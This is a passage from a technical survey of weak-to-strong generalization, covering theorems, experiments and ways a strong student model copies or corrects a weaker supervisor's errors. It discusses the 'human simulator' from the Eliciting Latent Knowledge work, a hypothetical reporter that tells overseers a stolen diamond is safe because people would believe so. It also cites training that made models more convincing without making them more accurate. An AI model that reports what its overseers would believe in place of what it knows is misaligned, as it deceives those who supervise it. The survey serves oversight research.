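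A lower cross-entropy does not guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose the correct answer to three questions is yes, and the supervisor assigns that answer probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01. It gets two of the three right, with an average cross-entropy of 1.98. A student that assigns 0.49 each time gets all three wrong, yet its average cross-entropy is 0.71. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether q, the share of disagreements on which the student is right, is above one half.

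Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the inequality on four language datasets with k = 100, using GPT-2 as the supervisor and the three larger GPT-2 models as students. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss on the true labels. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which the theorem allows only up to its error term. One reason was that the students couldn't fit the true labels well, and kept a substantial loss even when trained on them. Across these and some image datasets, the misfit tracked the gain more closely when the researchers replaced the true labels with the best strong model's predictions, which a strong model can match by construction.

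### Bounds that allow both gains and losses

Without assuming that the truth is within reach, theory can still limit how far the student moves from its supervisor's performance, but not in which direction. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove such a limit for classifiers. Write d for the average KL divergence between the weak labels and the student's predictions, which is what naive finetuning minimises. Then:

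supervisor loss − C · √d ≤ student loss ≤ supervisor loss + C · √d

C is a positive constant. A small d means the student performs much like its supervisor, while a large d allows either a large improvement or an equally large decline. Similarly, the gain on two-answer tasks, D(2q − 1), can range from −D to D.

Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. On a scale from 0 to 2, the calibration errors of student and supervisor differ by at most:

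2 · √(1 − exp(−d))

The difference is at most 0.2 when d is 0.01 and at most 0.62 when d is 0.1. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor must therefore be badly calibrated too.

Yao and colleagues trained students to pick the less harmful of two replies. With more passes through the data, the students imitated their supervisor more closely, including its mistakes, and their accuracy fell. The largest student, GPT-2-XL, ended up below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2. The students' calibration improved, because the smaller models they were imitating were better calibrated.

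The student's developers can compute d from unlabelled data, but they need true labels to compute the supervisor's loss or calibration error. Even with both numbers, they could not tell from the bounds whether the student had improved.

### Isolated and clustered errors

Lang and colleagues take a different approach, which applies directly to classification and depends on where the supervisor's errors lie. They assume that a good student tends to give similar examples the same answer. If a wrongly labelled example is similar to many correctly labelled ones, the student cannot copy the error without treating similar examples differently or getting the others wrong too.

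Take ten film reviews, all of them positive. The supervisor labels eight correctly and two as negative, so its accuracy is 80%. Arrange the reviews in a row, numbered 1 to 10, and link each one to the next if the two are paraphrases of each other. A student that copies all ten labels must give different answers to some of the linked reviews:

| Wrongly labelled reviews | Links on which a copying student changes its answer |
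|---|---|
| 3 and 7, in an unbroken row | 4 |
| 9 and 10, in an unbroken row | 1 |
| 9 and 10, linked to each other but not to review 8 | 0 |

If all ten reviews are linked in a row, a student that always gives linked reviews the same answer has to call all ten positive or all ten negative. Training favours positive, which contradicts two weak labels instead of eight, so the student corrects both errors. A student that gives linked reviews the same answer only most of the time can more easily copy the two errors at the end of the row, because its answer has to change only once along the row. If those two reviews aren't linked to the others, the student can copy both errors and still give all linked reviews the same answer. The supervisor's accuracy is the same in all three cases.

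Three definitions make this precise:

- **Neighbourhood.** Each example has a set of neighbours, such as all fluent paraphrases of a text. If one example is a neighbour of another, the reverse is also true.
- **Robustness.** A student is robust at an example if it gives all of the example's neighbours the same answer as the example itself.
- **Expansion.** Consider examples that share the same true answer, and take any set of correctly labelled ones on which some possible student is both right and robust. If the set is large enough, its neighbours must include more than a certain fraction of the wrongly labelled examples. That fraction is c times the set's share of the correctly labelled ones.

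For instance, if c is 0.8 and the student is right and robust on 90% of the correctly labelled examples, the neighbours of those examples include more than 72% of the wrongly labelled ones. The student gives these neighbours the same correct answer, so it corrects more than 72% of the errors.

The correction theorem turns this into a limit on the student's error. It applies separately to each group of examples with the same true answer. Let e be the supervisor's error rate in the group (below one half), D the disagreement rate and u the share of examples at which the student is not robust. Then:

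student error ≤ D + e · (1 − 1.5c) + u · 2e / (1 − 2e)

The theorem also requires D and u to be small enough that the student is right and robust on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled examples. If the task has two possible answers and the student is fully robust, the inequality then means that the student corrects at least a fraction 3c/4 of the supervisor's errors.

Suppose both e and D are 20%. If c is 1, the student corrects at least 75% of the errors, or 15% of all examples. That leaves at most 5% for new mistakes, so its error is at most 10%. If c is 0.5, the student is guaranteed to correct only 7.5% of all examples and can make new mistakes on up to 12.5%. Its error could then be as high as 25%, which is worse than the supervisor's.

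Disagreement has opposite effects in the two theorems. A larger misfit guarantees a larger gain, while a larger D weakens the expansion theorem's guarantee. The misfit theorem assumes that the strong model can represent the true function, which rules out disagreement that is harmful on average. The expansion theorem guarantees only a minimum number of corrections, so its bound must cover the case where all other disagreements are mistakes.

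Perfect robustness is unrealistic for a neural network, so Lang and colleagues also prove a version of their result for students that give most examples the same answer they give most of those examples' neighbours. This version assumes a stronger form of expansion that doesn't depend on a few unusual links.

They checked the condition on IMDb film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. A student that only counts words could copy this rule perfectly from those two counts, and would then correct none of its errors. The actual student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences, and it could not fit the rule exactly.

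Testing every possible set of reviews would take far too much computation. But the theorem requires expansion only for sets that a student could produce, so Lang and colleagues trained students on many samples and used the lowest expansion they found. They created neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error | 11% | 33% |
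| Disagreement rate | 12% | 29% |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Limit on student error | 5% | 37% |
| Actual student error | 4% | 35% |

The limits, which come from a tighter form of the theorem, correctly indicated that the student would beat the rule on negative reviews. They did not guarantee this for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than the rule. The formula gain = D(2q − 1) gives a q of about 0.79 for negative reviews and 0.47 for positive ones, so the same student was mostly right when it contradicted its supervisor on negative reviews but slightly more often wrong than right on positive ones. These values are approximate because the disagreement rates and student errors are each the worst of five training runs.

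The check required true labels. Lang and colleagues used them to sort the reviews by true answer and by whether the rule had labelled them correctly. They also had to know which of the two words was right to create some of the neighbours. They present the check as evidence that the assumption can hold on real data rather than as a tool for training. Without true labels, a developer could still measure D and test robustness by paraphrasing inputs, but could not measure e or c.

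### The number of weak labels

A student can also beat its supervisor without being more capable. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and student that learn the same kind of linear function by the same rule, trained to completion with no penalty on complicated solutions. Since the student can represent everything its supervisor can, the misfit theorem would predict no disagreement and no gain with unlimited data. With limited data, the student can end up better or worse than its supervisor.

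The training rule picks the smallest set of coefficients that fits the labels. Suppose the true answer is 1 times an input's first feature plus 0 times its second, so the true coefficients are (1, 0). The supervisor has learned (1, 0.5) from noisy data.

| Inputs that the supervisor labels | Student's coefficients | Squared error in the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 1.25 |
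| Both | (1, 0.5) | 0.25, the same as the supervisor |

A single example that points in the direction where the supervisor is right makes the student perfect, but one that points in the direction where the supervisor is wrong makes the student much worse. With two examples, the student copies its supervisor exactly. Realistic data varies more in some directions than in others, so a small sample mostly covers the directions with the most variation. The student keeps much of what its supervisor learned in those directions and loses much of the rest, which helps if the lost part contains more noise than signal.

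Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate how many weak labels the student needs to outperform its supervisor. Depending on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary, the student does so within one range of label counts, within two separate ranges, or at any count below the number of coefficients. Too few labels can leave the student without enough signal, while too many pass on the supervisor's noise.

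They also analyse a student with more features than its supervisor. How much of the supervisor's error the student picks up depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or features. If labels are scarcer, the student outperforms the supervisor only when the number of labels is within a limited range. If features are scarcer, the student must have more than a certain number of them to outperform the supervisor, and extra labels help by reducing random variation.

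These results are exact for linear models, but they match a pattern in larger ones. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite language model experiments in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. A developer who wanted to calculate the right number of labels in advance would know how many labels there are and could use unlabelled inputs to estimate how unevenly the inputs vary. But the developer would also need to know how noisy the supervisor's training data was, and would have to assume a particular statistical form for the ground truth.

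### Whether the student can reproduce the errors

An informal Bayesian argument applies even to students that no linear model describes. It treats the pretrained student as having many hypotheses about what its training examples have in common, some initially more plausible than others. In EleutherAI's description of weak-to-strong training, the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's imperfect habits than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior probability on the truth.

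Suppose a supervisor writes good replies 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, and the student learns from a sample of them. To imitate the supervisor faithfully, the student needs a hypothesis that mixes good and bad replies in those proportions. If it has only separate hypotheses for "good replies" and "bad replies", and both allow for some faulty examples, the data overwhelmingly favour "good replies". The student then treats the bad 10% as noise and doesn't imitate it.

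If the student does have the mixed hypothesis, the outcome depends on its prior and on the amount of data. Let the "good replies" hypothesis allow for 5% faulty examples. A sample of 100 replies, 10 of them bad, then favours the mixed hypothesis by a factor of:

(0.90 / 0.95)⁹⁰ × (0.10 / 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 8

If the student initially considered the mixed hypothesis a million times less likely, this evidence barely matters, and the student still learns to write good replies. After 1,000 replies in the same proportions, the factor is about 930 million, so the mixed hypothesis is ahead by more than 900 to 1, and the student learns to write bad replies 10% of the time.

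The result also depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. If the bad replies were random and the student allowed for 10% faulty examples instead of 5%, the two hypotheses would fit equally well and no amount of data would overturn the student's preference for good replies. But if the supervisor always fails on the same kind of question, a hypothesis that includes this failure predicts the data better than one that treats it as noise, and with enough examples the student will favour it.

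This argument is a way of thinking about neural networks rather than a theorem about them. It depends on the student's hypotheses and their prior probabilities, and there is no established way to read either from a network's weights. It also suggests that a more capable student is more likely both to have a hypothesis that matches the truth and to have one that matches its supervisor's mistakes.

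## Experiments with real weak models, scored against known answers

Nobody can yet tell from a network's weights whether it will copy its supervisor's errors, so experimenters train it on the supervisor's labels and use the true labels to count its corrections and mistakes. Burns and colleagues ran the first large set of such experiments in 2023, and other groups have since run similar ones on openly available models. The students are usually more accurate than their supervisors, but the gain varies widely between tasks.

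### The 2023 experiments

The models all came from the GPT-4 family and had been through pretraining only. The largest was GPT-4 itself, then OpenAI's most capable model, and its pretraining took about ten million times as much computation as that of the smallest. Burns and colleagues paired students and supervisors of many sizes on three kinds of task:

- 22 public language datasets, covering ethics, common-sense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects. Each question had two possible answers, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.
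- Chess puzzles, where the model has to name the best next move.
- Reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. The data were the comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, even with naive finetuning. The table gives PGR as a percentage.

| Task | PGR with naive finetuning | Effect of a larger student |
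|---|---|---|
| Language (median dataset) | Above 20% with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays roughly constant |

Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward modelling results as an open question.

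The auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the student's own current answer into its training target, made the biggest difference on the language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 trained this way on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. On many datasets, the student recovered nearly the whole gap.

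For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. This fits how the loss works, because it reinforces the student's own predictions, which are less often right when the student is small. The loss also failed to help, or did harm, on some datasets where the student and supervisor were close in size or where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels.

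Chained bootstrapping helped mainly in chess. With naive finetuning, chess accuracy levelled off as the student grew much larger than its supervisor, but it kept rising when the chain included two intermediate models. On the other tasks, PGR had not fallen as the size gap between student and supervisor widened, so there was less reason to expect smaller steps between models to help.

For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues prepared the student differently. They first trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without any data on which replies the raters had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same preparation. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned something about good replies from the text itself.

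### Which labels the students contradicted

After naive finetuning, students agreed with their supervisors on a larger share of test examples than the supervisors got right, so the students must have copied some errors. To see how many, Burns and colleagues measured agreement separately on the examples the supervisor got right and the ones it got wrong.

On a two-answer task, these two agreement rates determine q, the share of disagreements on which the student is right. Let e be the supervisor's error rate, a₁ the agreement rate where the supervisor is right, and a₂ the agreement rate where it is wrong. Then:

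corrections = e · (1 − a₂)

student's mistakes = (1 − e) · (1 − a₁)

q = corrections / (corrections + student's mistakes)

q exceeds one half only if the student contradicts wrong labels at more than (1 − e)/e times the rate at which it contradicts right ones. That factor is 2.3 for a supervisor with 70% accuracy and 9 for one with 90%.

The confidence loss considerably lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor, mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. The paper shows this in graphs, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the pattern for a supervisor with 70% accuracy.

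| | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement where the supervisor is right | 92% | 90% |
| Agreement where the supervisor is wrong | 70% | 40% |
| Corrections, as a share of all examples | 9% | 18% |
| Student's mistakes, as a share of all examples | 5.6% | 7% |
| q | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Overall agreement | 85.4% | 75% |
| Student accuracy | 73.4% | 81% |

In this example the loss adds some mistakes but far more corrections, so both D and q rise. In the right-hand column, the student is also right more often than it agrees with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues saw this in a handful of the settings where the loss worked best. With two possible answers, it can happen only if the student corrects more than half of its supervisor's errors.

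Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, especially where the supervisors were wrong. This is surprising because larger models have more capacity to imitate, and the students all received the same training. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of other pretrained models when finetuning data are limited.

Agreement also fell with student size in chess, but the extra disagreement didn't always improve accuracy. With the smallest supervisors, accuracy stayed about level as the student grew, and PGR was close to zero. The larger students contradicted their supervisors more often but lost about as many right moves as they gained. The same trend in D accompanied rising PGR on language tasks and flat or falling PGR in chess.

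### How students absorb errors during training

In these experiments, students overfitted to patterns in the supervisor's labels, and could do so before seeing any example twice. Overfitting more usually means memorising individual training examples after seeing them repeatedly. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the true labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. When the models were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout.

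When further training makes a student agree with its supervisor more but lowers its accuracy, the training must be removing more disagreements where the student was right than disagreements where it was wrong.

An experimenter could avoid this by stopping at the best moment, but finding that moment takes true labels. Burns and colleagues measured what such "cheating" would gain:

- In reward modelling, it raised PGR by around 5 percentage points compared with training to the end.
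- On language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end.
- On language tasks, it raised PGR by 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest.

Using weak labels to decide when to stop training captured only about a third of the possible benefit on language tasks. Held-out weak labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so a student that has learned those errors scores better on the held-out labels. The figures are probably a little too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one.

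The confidence loss reduced the problem. For pairs with a large gap, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones gained about 15 points of PGR under naive finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Yao and colleagues also warn that too much optimisation could make a student rely too heavily on weak labels.

### Whether the weak labels taught the student anything

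PGR compares the trained student with its supervisor rather than with the same model before training, so it can be positive even when training has made the student worse. Suppose a chess supervisor finds the right move in 30% of puzzles, the untrained student in 50%, the trained student in 45% and the ceiling model in 70%. PGR is 0.375, even though training on the weak labels lowered the student's accuracy by five percentage points.

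In the 2023 experiments, the models' pretraining data included chess games by fairly strong players, so the models could already solve some chess puzzles zero-shot, meaning without any finetuning. After training on labels from much weaker supervisors, some students solved fewer puzzles than a model of the same size did zero-shot. These students corrected some of their supervisors' moves, but they would have made more good moves without that training.

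Wrong labels may not be the only cause. When Burns and colleagues finetuned models only on correct answers to easy puzzles, the models improved on puzzles overall but did no better than zero-shot on hard ones, and sometimes slightly worse. A weak supervisor that is right mostly on easy puzzles could have a similar effect even if the student learned none of its errors.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that weak-to-strong training works only if the student beats the same model without weak supervision. They tested naive finetuning by training GPT-3.5-Turbo on solutions to mathematical word problems from three smaller models, each of which had first been trained on correct solutions. On both datasets and with all three supervisors, the finetuned student did no better than the original model, and it was often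 much worse.

This is a harder test than the 2023 experiments because GPT-3.5-Turbo had already been trained as a chatbot and could solve such problems on request. The GPT-4 family students in the 2023 experiments had only been pretrained, so they could learn from even imperfect labels what the task was and how to answer.

Burns and colleagues also tried prompting instead of finetuning on seven language tasks, describing the task with or without five correctly labelled examples. Most models did poorly, but the largest came close to their finetuned performance on many tasks when the prompt included the examples. With five weakly labelled examples instead, the largest students matched or beat naive finetuning on weak labels, though finetuning with the confidence loss was still generally better. The confidence loss worked best with these same large students, so some of its success may reflect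 how little they depended on the labels.

One likely reason is that the pretraining text contains human answers to such tasks. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. A model trained on those answers needs only a little supervision to learn which ones the trainer wants.

Burns and colleagues used image classification to test a case without this leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which learn to represent images without category labels. The researchers kept the DINO models frozen, trained a simple classifier on top of each with AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested it on 10,000 more.

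| Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

These students had never seen a category name, so they had no zero-shot performance. They learned the categories from AlexNet's labels, yet applied them more accurately than AlexNet did. The ViT student was the more accurate of the two despite its lower PGR, because its ceiling was much higher. The test shows that a student can correct its supervisor without having seen the answers beforehand. It doesn't show how well this would work for reasoning, because recognising objects depends mostly on how well a model represents images.

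Weak labels can also improve a language model's internal representations. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a frozen model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained with true labels reached 72% accuracy on average, or 78% if the model had first been finetuned on weak labels. Finetuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. The 78% was also noticeably better than the accuracy of the weakly trained student's own answers, so the student's activations contained some right answers that its output did not, although extracting them this way required true labels.

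### Later tests on open models

In 2024 EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. EleutherAI used 25 datasets and set aside four on which all the models were nearly perfect. The student beat its supervisor on each of the other 21.

The confidence loss gave much weaker results. It beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests of whether it helps on a typical dataset gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is consistent with the 2023 result, where the big gains came from much larger students. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on the 2023 graphs and found that the loss made little difference there either.

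EleutherAI also tried several other changes to the training, mostly without success. It suggests that the basic method may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. EleutherAI may instead have tried the wrong changes. Because results differed so much between datasets and model sizes, it concludes that anyone using the method would need a validation set with labels more reliable than the supervisor's.

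Goel and colleagues provide the best basis for estimating q. They trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters with the confidence loss, on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Their average accuracies were:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model | 86.3% |
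| Supervisor or ceiling model right | 89.2% |

PGR was about 0.46. Here the student also scored more than seven points higher than it had before training, so it did learn something from the weak labels. The supervisor had been more accurate than the untrained student because it had trained on the task, but the student surpassed it after training.

The last three rows of the table, together with the supervisor's accuracy, show how often only one of the two reference models was right. The ceiling model alone was right on 10.0% of examples (89.2 − 79.2), and the supervisor alone on 2.9% (89.2 − 86.3). The student answered 71.9% of the first group correctly, which gives corrections on about 7.2% of all examples. Its accuracy was 3.3 points above the supervisor's, so it must have made mistakes on about 3.9%:

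q ≈ 7.2 / (7.2 + 3.9) ≈ 0.65

This is close to an upper limit. It assumes that the student never corrected an error that the ceiling model shared. If it corrected a tenth of those errors, q would be about 0.62. The calculation is approximate because it combines averages over many pairs and tasks, but it suggests that these students were wrong at least a third of the time when they contradicted their supervisors. Random contradictions would have been wrong about 79% of the time.

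Goel and colleagues also asked why gains vary between tasks. Before training, they measured how similar the student's and supervisor's answers were, beyond the similarity that their accuracies alone would produce. The less similar the two were, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for those, the correlation fell to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. A student that makes different errors from its supervisor can correct more of the supervisor's mistakes and learn more from its correct answers.

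In the same study, Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two hard benchmarks and found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, a supervisor and student that are both highly capable would make more of the same mistakes, leaving fewer errors for the student to correct.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied how much pretraining the student had received while keeping its size fixed. As students, they used copies of two open models that the developers had saved at many points during pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were one-billion-parameter models from the same families. The task was to pick the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies.

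The earliest copies, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, were less accurate than their supervisors. Later copies overtook the supervisor and kept improving for a while, then levelled off and fluctuated. Since the task has two possible answers, a student less accurate than its supervisor is right in fewer than half of their disagreements, so its q is below one half. As pretraining progressed, the same architecture went from mostly wrong to mostly right when it disagreed with its supervisor.

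The accuracy with which a linear probe could read the right answers from a copy's activations predicted that copy's results well. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in results. This relation is partly due to the experiment's design, because the students were linear classifiers on top of frozen models, and such students can't make much use of knowledge that a linear probe can't read.

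Whether a student outperforms its teacher can also depend on the test examples. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) describes models that rate the quality of videos. Students trained on 27,000 videos with their teachers' ratings performed 0.15% worse than the teachers on familiar kinds of video but 6.05% better on unfamiliar kinds. The teachers' ratings were presumably most accurate on the familiar kinds, which left little for the students to improve.

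### Disagreement that discards what the supervisor wanted

All these experiments treat the true label as the only thing the student should learn. In practice, a supervisor may also specify preferences, such as tone or format, that have no independent correct answer. A student that favors its own predictions over its supervisor's labels may discard these preferences along with the supervisor's errors.

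Somerstep and colleagues had weak models teach a strong one to talk like a pirate, which separated the style the student should learn from the factual errors it should correct. In one example, the question was who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. The weak model Falcon-7B answered John Wayne, in pirate style, but the correct answer is Paul Newman. The ideal student would name Newman and keep the pirate voice.

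The student was GPT-4o-mini, and four small models took turns as its supervisor. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the student's answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. Somerstep and colleagues compared three training methods:

- A stand-in for the confidence loss. OpenAI doesn't let outside users change the loss for its models, so they gave the student two answers to each training question, the weak model's and its own.
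- Chained bootstrapping, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the intermediate model.
- Refinement, their own method. They showed the strong model a few weak answers as examples, had it answer the training questions again, and then trained it on these new answers.

The table averages the published scores over the four supervisors, on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

| Method | Content | Style |
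|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Chained bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 |

With the stand-in, the student kept most of its accuracy but learned little of the style. When Llama 2 was the supervisor, the student scored 7.92 for content and only 2.38 for style. With chaining, the student learned to talk like a pirate but also picked up the supervisors' factual errors.

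In the stand-in for the confidence loss, half of the training answers were in the student's ordinary voice from the start, so the student had a direct example of ignoring the style for every question. The real loss starts with only the weak labels and gradually adds the student's own answers, which might give the student time to learn the style first. The experiment shows that mixing a student's own answers into its training can weaken the effect of a legitimate instruction as well as that of a factual error, but it doesn't show how much of the style a student would lose under the real loss.

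A benchmark that scored only content would have rated the stand-in's plain answers highly, and dropping the pirate voice would have looked like a successful departure from a weak supervisor. Refinement avoided most of this trade-off between content and style because it took the facts from the strong model and used the weak answers as examples of the intended style. It still depended on the weak answers showing that style clearly. The style score fell to 5.7 with Falcon as the supervisor, compared with 7.7 or more for the other three.

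## Experiments with deliberately constructed supervisor errors

Real weak models differ both in how many mistakes they make and in which examples they get wrong, so benchmark results cannot easily separate the two effects. To separate them, an experimenter can construct supervisors by starting from the true labels, making a fixed number of them wrong, and varying only which ones. If students trained on these label sets differ in accuracy, the cause is the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes.

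Burns and colleagues ran three experiments with deliberately constructed supervisor errors. They expected the results to depend on how easily the student could imitate the errors. If two students would do equally well when trained on true labels, the one that imitates the errors more easily should gain less from naive finetuning.

### Predictable and random mistakes

In the first experiment, Burns and colleagues recorded the internal activations of a mid-sized model on SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained linear probes on them. Each supervisor used only some of the recorded features. Its student used the same features plus others, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the extra features no weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with true labels and then labelled another 13,000.

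The students improved very little. They agreed with their supervisors on far more test questions than the supervisors got right, so they had copied many of the errors. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the data were limited and the training included a mild penalty on large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisors' accuracy. This time the students became much more accurate than their labels. Random mistakes tend to cancel out across similar examples. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong and a student gives the same answer to all questions of one kind. With 11 such questions, most labels are wrong about 8% of the time, and with 101, less than once in 10,000. But if the supervisor always fails on that kind of question, most labels are wrong however many questions there are.

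A third version randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones. For example, if the supervisor was right 80% of the time and a fifth of its labels were then flipped, 68% of the labels would be right, but the student would still reach about 80% accuracy. If the supervisor instead had 68% accuracy and made only predictable errors, the student would stay near 68%.

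### Six error patterns at one error rate

In the second experiment, Burns and colleagues finetuned whole language models. They made six sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate as a real weak model.

| Label set | Where the labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak model | Where the real weak model is wrong |
| Random | On randomly chosen examples |
| Longest prompts | On the examples with the most characters |
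| Shortest prompts | On the examples with the fewest characters |
| Ceiling model unsure | Where the ceiling model is least confident |
| Ceiling model confidently right | Where the ceiling model is right and most confident |

PGR varied widely between the six sets, as did the timing of the damage. With a real weak model's labels, students often improved at first and later learned the errors, as in the main experiments. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster, because prompt length is an easy rule to pick up. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. The rise and fall seen on the benchmarks therefore depends on the errors having a pattern that the student can learn.

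The last two sets vary what the student knows about the mislabelled examples. In one, the errors fall on examples where the ceiling model is unsure, so the student has little knowledge to correct them with. In the other, they fall on examples that the ceiling model confidently gets right. The student knows enough to correct these labels, but training on them penalises it for doing so. It could keep its own answers or learn to reverse the ones it is surest of.

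Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to choose errors from which students generalise well. Random noise is one example, but it is very unlike the mistakes people make.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues added a line to every prompt giving the weak model's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could imitate every weak label just by repeating the verdict.

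| Average PGR | Original tasks | Verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The added line did not remove any of the student's knowledge or change the weak labels, yet nearly all of the gain disappeared. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average fell almost as low. One likely reason is that the loss's warm-up gives the student's own answer little weight early in training, when a student would learn to repeat the supervisor's verdict. Once the student has learned to do this, the confidence loss reinforces the supervisor's answer as the student's own.

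This is an extreme case because the verdict was in the test prompts as well. A student would normally have to predict its supervisor's answer from the question alone.

### The human simulator

The experiment addresses an older worry about models that are good at predicting people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera in the vault will show, and to do this well it must represent whether someone will tamper with the camera. Its developers see only the video. They train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using people's answers as labels.

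This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" would put the system's own information into words. A "human simulator" would answer with whatever a person watching the video would believe. In simple situations, where people answer correctly, both give the same answers, so the training loss doesn't favour either. They differ when someone has stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera too cleverly for people to notice. The direct translator would then report the theft, while the human simulator would answer that the diamond is safe.

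Christiano and colleagues note that if the labels contain human mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does because it reproduces those mistakes. A student that simulated its supervisor perfectly would never contradict it.

### Why human mistakes may be easier to imitate

A small model's errors may be a poor stand-in for a person's, because large models have had far more practice at predicting people's mistakes. Human supervision has already caused problems of this kind. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which finetuning on faulty human labels made language models worse, and other work in which training on human ratings made models more convincing without making them more accurate.

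Human mistakes also have a pattern, since people mostly fail on hard questions. Burns and colleagues tested part of this by training models only on correctly labelled examples and varying how hard those examples were. They measured difficulty by how large a model had to be to answer an example reliably, and kept the number of training examples constant. Accuracy generally rose when they included harder examples. A supervisor who can label only easy questions therefore puts the student at a disadvantage, even if all the labels are right. But large models trained on easy examples often did well on the whole test set, so reliable labels for easy questions may be more useful than their difficulty suggests.

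### Misleading correlations in the training data

Some predictable errors come from spurious correlations in the supervisor's training data. For example, most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a classifier can score well by relying on the background. It then misclassifies the rare camel in a pasture.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, varied the share of such atypical examples in the supervisor's training data and, separately, in the data that it labelled for the student. They first solved a linear model of the problem. The formulas are simplest if the student has plenty of weak labels and represents typicality quite differently from its supervisor. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then:

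supervisor error = p + m · (c − a)²

student error = 1 + m · (b − a)²

Here a, b and c are the shares of atypical examples in the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data. The number p is the ratio of the features the supervisor uses to those the task needs, and m measures how far apart typical and atypical examples lie in the supervisor's features. With p = 2, m = 20 and a balanced test (c = 50%), the formulas give:

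| Atypical share, supervisor's data | Atypical share, student's data | Supervisor error | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
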